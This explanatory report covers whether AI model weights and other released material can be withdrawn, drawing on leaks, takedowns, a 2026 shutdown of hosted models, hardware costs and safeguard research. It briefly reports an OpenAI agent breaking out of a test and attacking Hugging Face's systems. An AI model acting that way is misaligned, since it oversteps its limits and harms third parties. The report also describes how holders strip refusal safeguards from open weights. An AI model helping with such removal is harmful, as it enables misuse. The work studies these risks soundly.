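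Suppression is more likely to backfire when it is visible and looks unfair. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) argues that censors usually avoid an outcry by hiding what they do, discrediting the target, presenting the censorship as something else, going through official procedures or intimidating people.

However, a widely publicized measure does not always attract new users. The sanctions on Tornado Cash made news around the world, but the number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to about 70. Curious people can see a photograph or copy a line of digits with one click, but trying Tornado Cash meant risking money and possibly prosecution. The Streisand effect is therefore probably strongest for small, harmless-looking items that people can pass on easily, and weaker for anything difficult or risky to use.

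### Harm from many users and harm from one

In most of these cases, making access harder reduced casual use, but determined users kept their access. British users visited the blocked sites far less, though some got VPNs. Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* acknowledges that "technologically sophisticated users" could get around the blocks. Tornado Cash lost nearly three quarters of its traffic, but its pools stayed open to anyone with the skill to reach them. The withdrawn datasets are the partial exception, but hardly anyone had tried to make them harder to access.

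Whether this is good enough depends on how the harm arises. A film studio loses a little money with each person who watches a pirated copy instead of paying. If friction turns away 90% of the pirates, it removes about 90% of the loss, and the studio can ignore the remainder. With other kinds of harm, a single person can do most of the damage, for example by using a leaked tool to shut down a hospital's computers. Suppose $N$ people use the tool and each has a small, independent probability $p$ of causing the disaster. Then the chance that at least one of them does is:

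$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If friction turns away 90% of 10,000 users, 1,000 remain. When each user's chance $p$ of causing a disaster is one in a thousand, the chance of disaster falls only from nearly 100% to 63%. But when $p$ is one in 100,000, it falls from 9.5% to 1.0%, almost as large a reduction as the one for film piracy. So friction can still help against a disaster that one person could cause, if such people are so rare that there are probably none among the users.

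That second result holds only if friction turns away dangerous users as readily as harmless ones. The evidence suggests it usually doesn't. In 2012, the people who turned to VPNs were The Pirate Bay's heaviest users. A state-backed hacking group with stolen money to launder has far more reason to persist than someone hiding a donation from acquaintances. If friction turns away 9,000 harmless people but not the one dangerous person, the risk is unchanged.

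Where capable people already have other tools, a release adds little risk, whether or not it is taken down. Friction helps most against people who want to do harm but lack the skill or patience to get past a moderate obstacle. With printed guns, friction could reduce street crime, which grows with the number of people who make them, but it is less likely to prevent an assassination, which takes only one gun.

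## What happened when model weights were leaked, withdrawn or published

The evidence on model weights is a series of incidents that show how fast copies spread and how much a developer or host could do about it. Hardly any of these incidents come with figures on how many people used the files. In the first well-known case, Meta had tried to limit who received the weights.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at universities, government agencies and other organisations. Researchers had to apply for access and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the complete package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

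A restricted release like this fails as soon as one recipient passes the files on. Suppose Meta had approved 500 people and each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak would be $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or about 92%. That June, two US senators told Meta that its vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to the press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). Stricter vetting would have helped, but to bring the chance of a leak among 500 people below 10%, each person's chance of leaking the files would have to be about one in 5,000.

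Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In one of these, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a tool for downloading LLaMA. GitHub removed the project and all its forks (copies that other users keep in their own accounts), 403 projects in total, but the weights were still on BitTorrent.

The requests probably had more effect on people who cared about the licence. Stanford researchers trained a version of LLaMA called Alpaca to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* notes the irony that people with bad intentions would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Meta achieved part of the second of the five meanings of withdrawal, since some public copies and links disappeared, and a little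 of the fourth, since its copyright claim put people who shared the weights at legal risk.

The models' size was less of a barrier to running them than one might expect. Within weeks, one user was running the largest model, which had 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on a single data-centre chip. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook.

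### Models withdrawn by their developers

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* dates the release to Monday 15 April, and Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* dates it to Tuesday, a difference that may just reflect time zones. The team apologised on 16 April for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, in a post that Android Authority reproduced.

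By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had already put WizardLM-2 on its own servers and later published its own toxicity results. Another hosting company, DeepInfra, still listed the smaller version well over a year later. Its page, *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024), also advertises Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was not released until then.

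Microsoft therefore achieved recall only in the first sense, an end to official distribution. A few hours online had been enough to put the model beyond full recall, because hobbyists and hosting companies were eager to try it. The stakes were fairly low because Microsoft had made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning, or training further, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The release therefore added, at most, the risk created by that extra training.

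The AI company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The model had been public for nearly two years. Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child abuse images in LAION, a database used to train it, and had identified this lightly filtered model as the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. One of them, David Thiel, wanted developers to withdraw models that could still produce abuse images. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available.

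After the original page disappeared, a user who wanted to train the model further reported in a forum thread, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, that they couldn't download it or accept its licence. Another user replied with a link to a Hugging Face page with the same content. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* also labels a Hugging Face page as a mirror of the deprecated original. Runway, like Microsoft, had ended only its own distribution. Hugging Face could have made the model harder to find by removing the mirrors, but it left them up.

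The clearest attempted withdrawal of 2026 also involved Microsoft. On 22 July it released six versions of Mage-Flow, a small model for making and editing images, according to Microsoft's project page, *Mage*. Around the end of the month the main version disappeared from Hugging Face, for reasons that remain unclear. M-vdBerg posted a copy they had saved, *Mage-Flow*, and promised to remove it if anyone with rights to the model objected. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offered the files repackaged for a popular image-making program.

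Microsoft would have a harder time demanding takedowns of Mage-Flow than Meta had with LLaMA, because it released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model. Meta had never permitted strangers to share LLaMA. Using a mirror adds a new risk, since people have to trust whoever runs it. M-vdBerg says the copy is identical to the original and publishes checksums (short codes that change if a file changes), but left blank the line that should identify the official version it came from. Someone who never had the original can check only that the download matches M-vdBerg's copy.

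### A host deletes 50,000 models

In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share models for generating images, announced that it would ban models of real people. Many users had used these models to make pornography of people without their consent. Civitai had tolerated this until the companies that process its card payments pressured it. Those companies had leverage because they could do without Civitai, which needed them to stay in business.

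Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. Using their list, a reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders short notice, and a volunteer group with hundreds of members used the time to save what they could. They were still uploading copies when the article appeared. They gave the copies meaningless names so that searching for a celebrity on Hugging Face would find nothing, and kept a separate index identifying each one.

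This was withdrawal in the second meaning, and it worked better than any of the others. If the two counts are roughly right, about nine in ten of the deleted models had not reappeared on Hugging Face by then, although some may have been on other sites or private computers. The number of surviving copies may explain why. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was one file that a great many people held, whereas Civitai deleted tens of thousands of files, many of which probably had only a few holders each.

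Casual visitors to Civitai can no longer come across these models, so fewer people probably use them. That is little comfort to a woman depicted by one of the 5,000, because anyone who knows about the index can keep making images of her as long as one copy survives.

Hugging Face could do more by comparing every upload with the Zurich list, which includes a hash for each model, a code computed from the file's contents. The volunteers' index uses the same hashes. Hugging Face could then reject exact matches regardless of their names. An uploader could defeat the check by changing the file slightly, so it would stop only people who uploaded unaltered copies. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

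### The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government recalled a hosted model for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about conducting a cyberattack.

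On 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison, who had run LLaMA on a laptop three years earlier, wrote a script to send Fable 5 a message every minute. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), he logged the last successful reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59, about four and a half hours after Anthropic received the directive.

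In late June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services regained access soon after. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

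Switching off a model may be unwise even when it is possible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the shutdown removed very little danger, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that argument. The order was aimed at foreigners but led to Americans losing access too, much as they had once downloaded weaker browsers because of the export rules on encryption. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the suspension might interrupt companies' sales or coding tools that called Fable 5 behind the scenes.

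### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July. Within days, the company had too many users for its computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot had already promised to publish the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines. It released all 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July.

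In the 11 days between the launch and the release, American officials accused Moonshot of copying American models and using banned chips. They also considered restricting Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The proposals included emergency powers over commercial transactions, a ban on the models in government systems, disclosure rules, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. On 24 July, 25 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined within three days, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). Just Security later counted 179 signatories, not including those three. Anthropic did not sign, but said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights.

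The table sets out what the US government did or could do in each case.

| Meaning of withdrawal | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 12 June | Kimi K3 after 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Ending official distribution | Anthropic complied within five hours | No direct power over Moonshot, though the Chinese government has it |
| Removing public copies | No public copies reported | Could order American hosts to delete the files |
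| Destroying all copies | Conceivable, because few companies hold the weights | Not feasible |
| Making use unlawful | The order covered all foreign nationals | Could ban use by Americans, but could hardly detect it on private machines |
| Making the copies useless | Customers had no copies, so the service simply stopped | No means of doing so |

The American government's strongest remaining option against Kimi K3 is probably to put pressure on cloud companies. Most people cannot run a model this large at home, so they depend on Moonshot or on another company with enough hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American, expected large American platforms such as Databricks to offer the model. The government could easily enforce a ban on offering it against such companies, because they have offices and licences to lose. Many American businesses would then switch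 to another model, because that is much less trouble than renting and managing the hardware themselves.

Hosts abroad could keep offering open models despite a US ban. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that a ban would do nothing about the cyber threats these models might pose, since everyone outside the United States would still have access. That is a good argument about foreign attackers, but it is weaker for careless or opportunistic people in the United States, who might not bother to find a foreign host.

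Just Security proposes requiring safety tests before a model can enter the American market, and allowing its removal if later tests reveal a flaw. Removal would be close to a full recall for Fable 5, but for Kimi K3 it would stop lawful businesses from offering the model while every downloaded copy still worked. Testing is far more useful before the weights are public than afterwards, but Moonshot doesn't need American permission to publish.

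### Hosted models can escape too

Anthropic could recall Fable 5 because it and its partners controlled the weights. But if an intruder or an employee copied the weights, that copy would keep working even if Anthropic turned off its own service. The copy might then become public, as LLaMA's restricted weights did as soon as one person posted them. A hosted model is therefore recallable only while the company keeps its weights secure, and outsiders have no good way to check whether it does.

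A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said Moonshot had done this with Fable 5 and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from other models.

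The dates make the charge about Fable 5 less likely. Customers could use it from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, which gave Moonshot about 18 days of access before it launched Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had to gather the answers and finish training in that time, and most of those days fell in the two weeks before the launch. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have distilled older American models, which had been available for longer and which Kratsios also mentioned.

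Whatever happened with Kimi K3, distillation limits what a shutdown can achieve. Turning off a model stops people from collecting more answers, but it can't recall the ones they have saved. If a rival has trained an open-weight model on those answers, some of the hosted model's ability is now in a file that no one can withdraw. The imitation may well be worse than the original. On benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 generally scored below Fable 5. A provider that notices suspicious use early can also limit the damage by closing the accounts involved, but it has no similar remedy for a stolen copy of the weights.

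Using the off switch may also persuade people to choose models that don't have one. European lawmakers called the American power over Fable 5 a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say it was no coincidence that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, and that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model the day after that. Models take longer than that to train, so the shutdown affected at most the timing and the advertising. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, so the shutdown can't explain it, though it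 gave customers another reason to switch.

That July, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with an American hosted model, but the model's safeguards treated the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A provider's control over a hosted model can hinder defenders as well as attackers, so people who expect to need a model in an emergency have a good reason to keep one that nobody can turn off.

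### Modified versions and missing fixes

Published models rarely stay in their original form. LLaMA was the basis for Alpaca and for a chatbot that users prompted into hate speech. The chatbot's creator said he had obtained the weights legitimately. People converted Mage-Flow into formats for ordinary computers, and those versions remained available after Microsoft's pages had gone, according to Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. Some derived models are much more important. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and Rio's model as built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models would be unaffected if Alibaba took down the original files.

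Modified versions make withdrawal difficult even in the second sense, because a host has to decide which files count as the withdrawn model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches the original's. The name may not identify the model either. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 simply as a fine-tuned Mixtral, which was true. Hosts also have to judge whether to remove a modified model when its parent is allowed. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified model that its uploader marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found many similar models still there in November.

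Removing images from a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. By August 2024 LAION had deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images from its database. Future models trained on the cleaned version will not learn from those images, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained, and the deletion didn't change any copy of it. Withdrawing photographs likewise didn't change the face-recognition software that researchers had already trained on them.

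Developers can't push a fix to released weights, because the program that runs them works the same without an internet connection. The fix usually comes as a new set of weights, so anyone who has fine-tuned the old set and wants the fix has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing on the new one. Many hobbyists who upload modified models will never do this.

Other holders won't want the fix. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older, weaker model. Users complained that Fable 5 was now worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, but they could no longer use the June version. If Anthropic had published the weights in June, many of these users would surely have kept the old version, including some with no bad intentions.

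For very large models, a fix may still reach most users. If a dozen cloud companies serve nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3, and they all adopt a corrected version, most users will have it within days without doing anything. Content networks fixed many websites this way after the FREAK attack. This works only if the hosts agree that the new version is better, and it doesn't fix private copies, which a determined attacker would use.

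Old copies lose much of their appeal as better models appear. Few people would choose the 2023 LLaMA for ordinary work in 2026. But an outdated model can still be the favourite for a particular misuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was old by August 2024, and newer models made better pictures, but its weak filters were part of what made it attractive for explicit images. For people who wanted such images, newer models with stronger filters were no substitute.

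## Technical tests of what a holder of released weights can do

Anyone who copied DeCSS in 1999 could run it on a home computer, but someone who downloads a large AI model may not own hardware that can run it. The number of copies is therefore an even worse guide to actual use than the download count was for the Liberator. However, running a model of a given size keeps getting cheaper, so the number of copy holders who can use it is growing.

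### Size and cost compared with the older files

The table compares the three older files with three models. The sizes of the older files and everything in the last column are rough estimates. The 30-billion-parameter row represents the many models of about that size. The sizes in that row and the next assume 4 bits per parameter.

| | Size | Equipment needed | Cost of making it anew | Who could make it |
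|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | A few megabytes | Home computer | Months of a programmer's time | Thousands of programmers |
| DeCSS | Kilobytes | Home computer with a DVD drive | Days or weeks of work | Most good programmers, once the method was public |
| Liberator | A few megabytes | 3D printer ($8,000 in 2013, from $250 by 2025) | Months of design and testing | Skilled hobbyists |
| Model with 30 billion parameters | About 15 gigabytes | One gaming graphics card | Millions of dollars | Perhaps a hundred organisations |
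| K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | About 190 gigabytes | Two data-centre chips | Millions of dollars | Dozens of organisations |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,561 gigabytes | 8 to 32 data-centre chips | Tens of millions of dollars at least | Probably fewer than 20 companies |

PGP's source code filled a 900-page book, or 2.7 million characters at 3,000 characters a page. Kimi K3's weights are nearly 600,000 times as large. Printing them as text, as Zimmermann's company did with PGP's code, would take about a billion pages.

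The training costs in the table come from a common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, gives $N$ as 104 billion. If $D$ was 30 trillion, a guess based on other recent models, then $C$ is about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI, performs perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so training would take 13 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $26 million. This covers one successful training run, but not salaries, data or failed experiments. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 put the full cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

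Weights are in one respect easier to control than the older files, because very few companies could replace Kimi K3, while programmers in dozens of countries could have replaced PGP. This advantage lasts only until someone publishes the weights, since nobody outside those companies then needs to make the model again. It also shrinks with time. Moonshot says Kimi K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier, so later developers should be able to match a given model for less money.

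### What it takes to keep and run Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 with most of its parameters already stored at 4 bits each. At exactly 4 bits, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up

$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or 1.4 terabytes. The real files are about 11% larger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI hardware, measured all 96 of them at 1,560.94 gigabytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, also gives 1.56 terabytes. The 4-bit format needs an extra scaling number for each small block of parameters, and some parts of the model use more than 4 bits.

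The files take about three and a half hours to download at 1 gigabit per second, or a day and a half on a home connection a tenth as fast. They fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive, so their size hardly stops anyone from keeping a copy. Size is more of an obstacle for people who want to offer copies to the public. The uploader of *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version, asks for donations and writes that storage on Hugging Face is becoming "the main bottleneck". Public mirrors of very large models may therefore be fewer and easier to remove than mirrors of DeCSS were, though people can keep private copies for years at no cost.

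Running the model is much harder. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of 896 smaller networks, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. But the experts change from token to token, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be in fast memory.

That memory is on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The weights take up 1,561 gigabytes and each H200 has 141, so they need at least 12 of these chips. In practice they need 16, because the usual way of splitting the model requires a number of chips that divides evenly into both 96 and 7,168, two dimensions of its design. The only such numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and 16 is the smallest that provides enough memory. The chips also need spare memory for the conversation itself.

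In late July 2026, a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that Kimi K3 ran on 16 H200 GPUs. It took 13 minutes to start and produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, which is somewhat faster than people read, although the model spends many of those tokens reasoning before it answers. With 54 simultaneous requests, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total. Buying the two servers needed to hold these GPUs would cost several hundred thousand dollars, which rules out nearly all hobbyists and most small criminal groups.

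### How the hardware barrier weakens

Few people need to buy the servers, because they can rent them. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s the day after the weights came out. The four rented machines downloaded their copies in about 32 minutes, and the model was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started. The 32 chips cost $64 an hour, a discounted rate for machines that Hyperstack can take back at short notice. At the speed the H200 user reached, ten million tokens would take 19 hours and cost about $1,200. The older H100s were probably slower, so the cost might be two or three times as high, but many people could still afford it.

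Hyperstack sells this service, so it has a reason to make it look easy. But it published its logs and measurements, and other engineers got the model running on similar hardware within days. The rental company knows who paid, and governments have some legal power over such companies. But a customer who looks legitimate can still do a lot of harm in 19 hours.

Newer chips also have more memory. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, but only 16 H200s. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, it can "barely fit" on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. So one server that a company department could buy can now hold a model that would need four servers of H100s.

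Better software can make a released model faster on the same hardware. vLLM and its partners trained a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens, which Kimi K3 then checks in a single pass. For one user on 16 recent chips, this raised the speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second without reducing accuracy. An independent programmer had also rewritten part of Moonshot's code to make it faster on H100s, and vLLM tested and adopted the improvements within a day. These speedups benefit anyone with a copy of the model, whatever they use it for.

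Compressing Kimi K3 to 2.5 bits per parameter would shrink it to about 875 gigabytes, which fits on one eight-H200 server instead of two. Storing parameters less precisely usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, and Kimi K3 has less precision to lose than most models because Moonshot had already cut it to 4 bits.

For most purposes, the easier way around the barrier is to use a smaller model. Developers can distil one from a large model or build one with newer methods that make small models better. *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a model with 375 billion parameters, under a seventh as many as Kimi K3. On most tests of coding and multi-step tasks with tools, the model ranked first or second among the open-weight models in the paper's comparison. It was clearly weaker on expert-level science, where GLM-5.2 scored far higher on one test of advanced problem-solving. A small model may therefore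 match a large one at routine work well before it does so at the scientific tasks that worry governments most.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. Even if the delay were twice as long, hardware prices would delay ordinary people's access to a new ability by only a year or two.

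The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that the hardware and skill needed for the largest models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups. It also notes that this protection weakens if one professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. People with little skill can then download the altered version, though they still need the means to run it.

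### How models age

Kimi K3's weights are fixed numbers, so in 2030 it will be able to do everything it could do in July 2026. It will seem worse only because newer models are better.

The newest open models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its general index of ability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyberattack skills as closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

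By this estimate, a new open model has the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, and people who download its weights can keep them for good.

AISI published its estimate before the release of Kimi K3's weights, and Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought Kimi K3 looked like a significant advance on the open models tested. British and American government testers then examined it jointly, and Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* reported the results. On a test based on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the strongest American models scored 76%. In the hardest part, running the attacker's own code on the target, Kimi K3 succeeded in none of the 41 cases and the American models succeeded in 20 on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the American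 models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have had less capable help from them. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help build attack tools.

How much less dangerous a released model becomes as it ages depends on the kind of harm. Some harms require the attacker to be more capable than the defender. A fraudster trying to get messages past a bank's filter does worse each time the bank upgrades it. The same is true of someone looking for unknown flaws in well-maintained software, because the software's owners can search it first with a newer model. A 2026 model will probably be a poor tool for such attacks by 2028.

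Other harms need only a fixed level of ability. A model that can make a convincing fake nude of a classmate will still be able to do so in ten years, and the picture will hurt her just as much even if newer models make better ones. Help with a biological weapon is mostly of this kind too, because human bodies don't become more resistant to pathogens as models improve. Governments can still improve their defences, for example by making companies screen orders for DNA.

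Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Kimi K3's score on those 41 Chrome flaws will not drop, but the flaws matter less as people update their browsers. Those updates do little to protect a hospital that still runs ten-year-old software, so the model's absolute ability matters most to an attacker who picks such victims.

Old weights become more dangerous with time in one respect, because cheaper hardware lets more people run them. But their marginal risk can fall once several newer open models can do the same harmful thing, because someone who wants that ability no longer needs the old file. Destroying every copy of it would then do little to prevent the harm, which is no less likely than before.

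### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI could undo a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it hosted the model, but it could not undo its release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Developers of open models therefore have to do their safety work before release.

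Developers can test what a holder of released weights could do by acting as the attacker themselves. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse, and compared the results with other models. The retrained versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. They may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but they did not advance the frontier much.

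This is the right kind of test for marginal risk because it measures what a determined holder could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves as released. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and an attacker in 2028 will have better training methods and tools than the testers had in 2025. The result is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what people will eventually do with the weights.

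### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, a holder can't bring the knowledge back just by removing a safeguard. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons filtered out. To filter the text, they used a quick search for suspicious terms to pick out documents, then a small trained model to select which of those to remove.

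The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents.

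A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance by connecting it to a search engine. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find or takes expertise to piece together, and does little about instructions that are easy to find online. An attacker with enough good text could also train the model on it, and 300 million tokens is small compared with the trillions that developers use. Many attackers would find it harder to collect that much useful text than to train on it.

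Filtering worked less well in other tests. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about weapons of mass destruction from the training data, and the model's margin above random guessing on harmful questions shrank by about a third. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of some of the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another fails.

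Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but that it doesn't work well for narrow topics or for simple tendencies such as rudeness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, make a similar distinction between complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, and easy ones, such as writing offensive text. This makes sense, because a model that already writes fluently needs little further training to write insults, but a lot to learn virology.

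Filtering training data is hardest for cyberattacks, because the text that teaches a model to find and exploit flaws largely overlaps with the text that teaches it to write and repair software, and no company wants to sell a model that can't program. It is also unclear how well filtering works at the scale of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a few documents that the filter misses may be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove.

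### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Most developers rely on training a finished model to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights have often removed this safeguard, usually with little effort. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained specifically to disable it.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining while training their model, and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attacks failed. Their safeguards withstood many of the attacks they tried. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined defences of this type and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently durable safeguard fail. They warned more broadly that such evaluations easily mislead people, because a defence that survives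 the attacks its inventors thought of may not survive others.

Another approach, called unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can reverse unlearning techniques. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, these techniques have been shown to hide knowledge more than remove it, which would explain why it returns so easily.

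Casper and colleagues expect that a holder can undo any safeguard with enough data and further training, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. A safeguard would still be valuable if removing it cost nearly as much as training a new model, because hardly anyone could afford that. Current methods are nowhere near that level. Since one person can publish a modified version for everyone else, a safeguard has to defeat the most capable attacker who is willing to share, rather than the average one.

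The framework also describes studies that measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. The increase is greater for larger models, presumably because they have more dangerous capabilities for the safeguards to suppress. Weak safeguards are therefore a bigger problem for the models companies are releasing now than for the small ones on which researchers usually test their defences.

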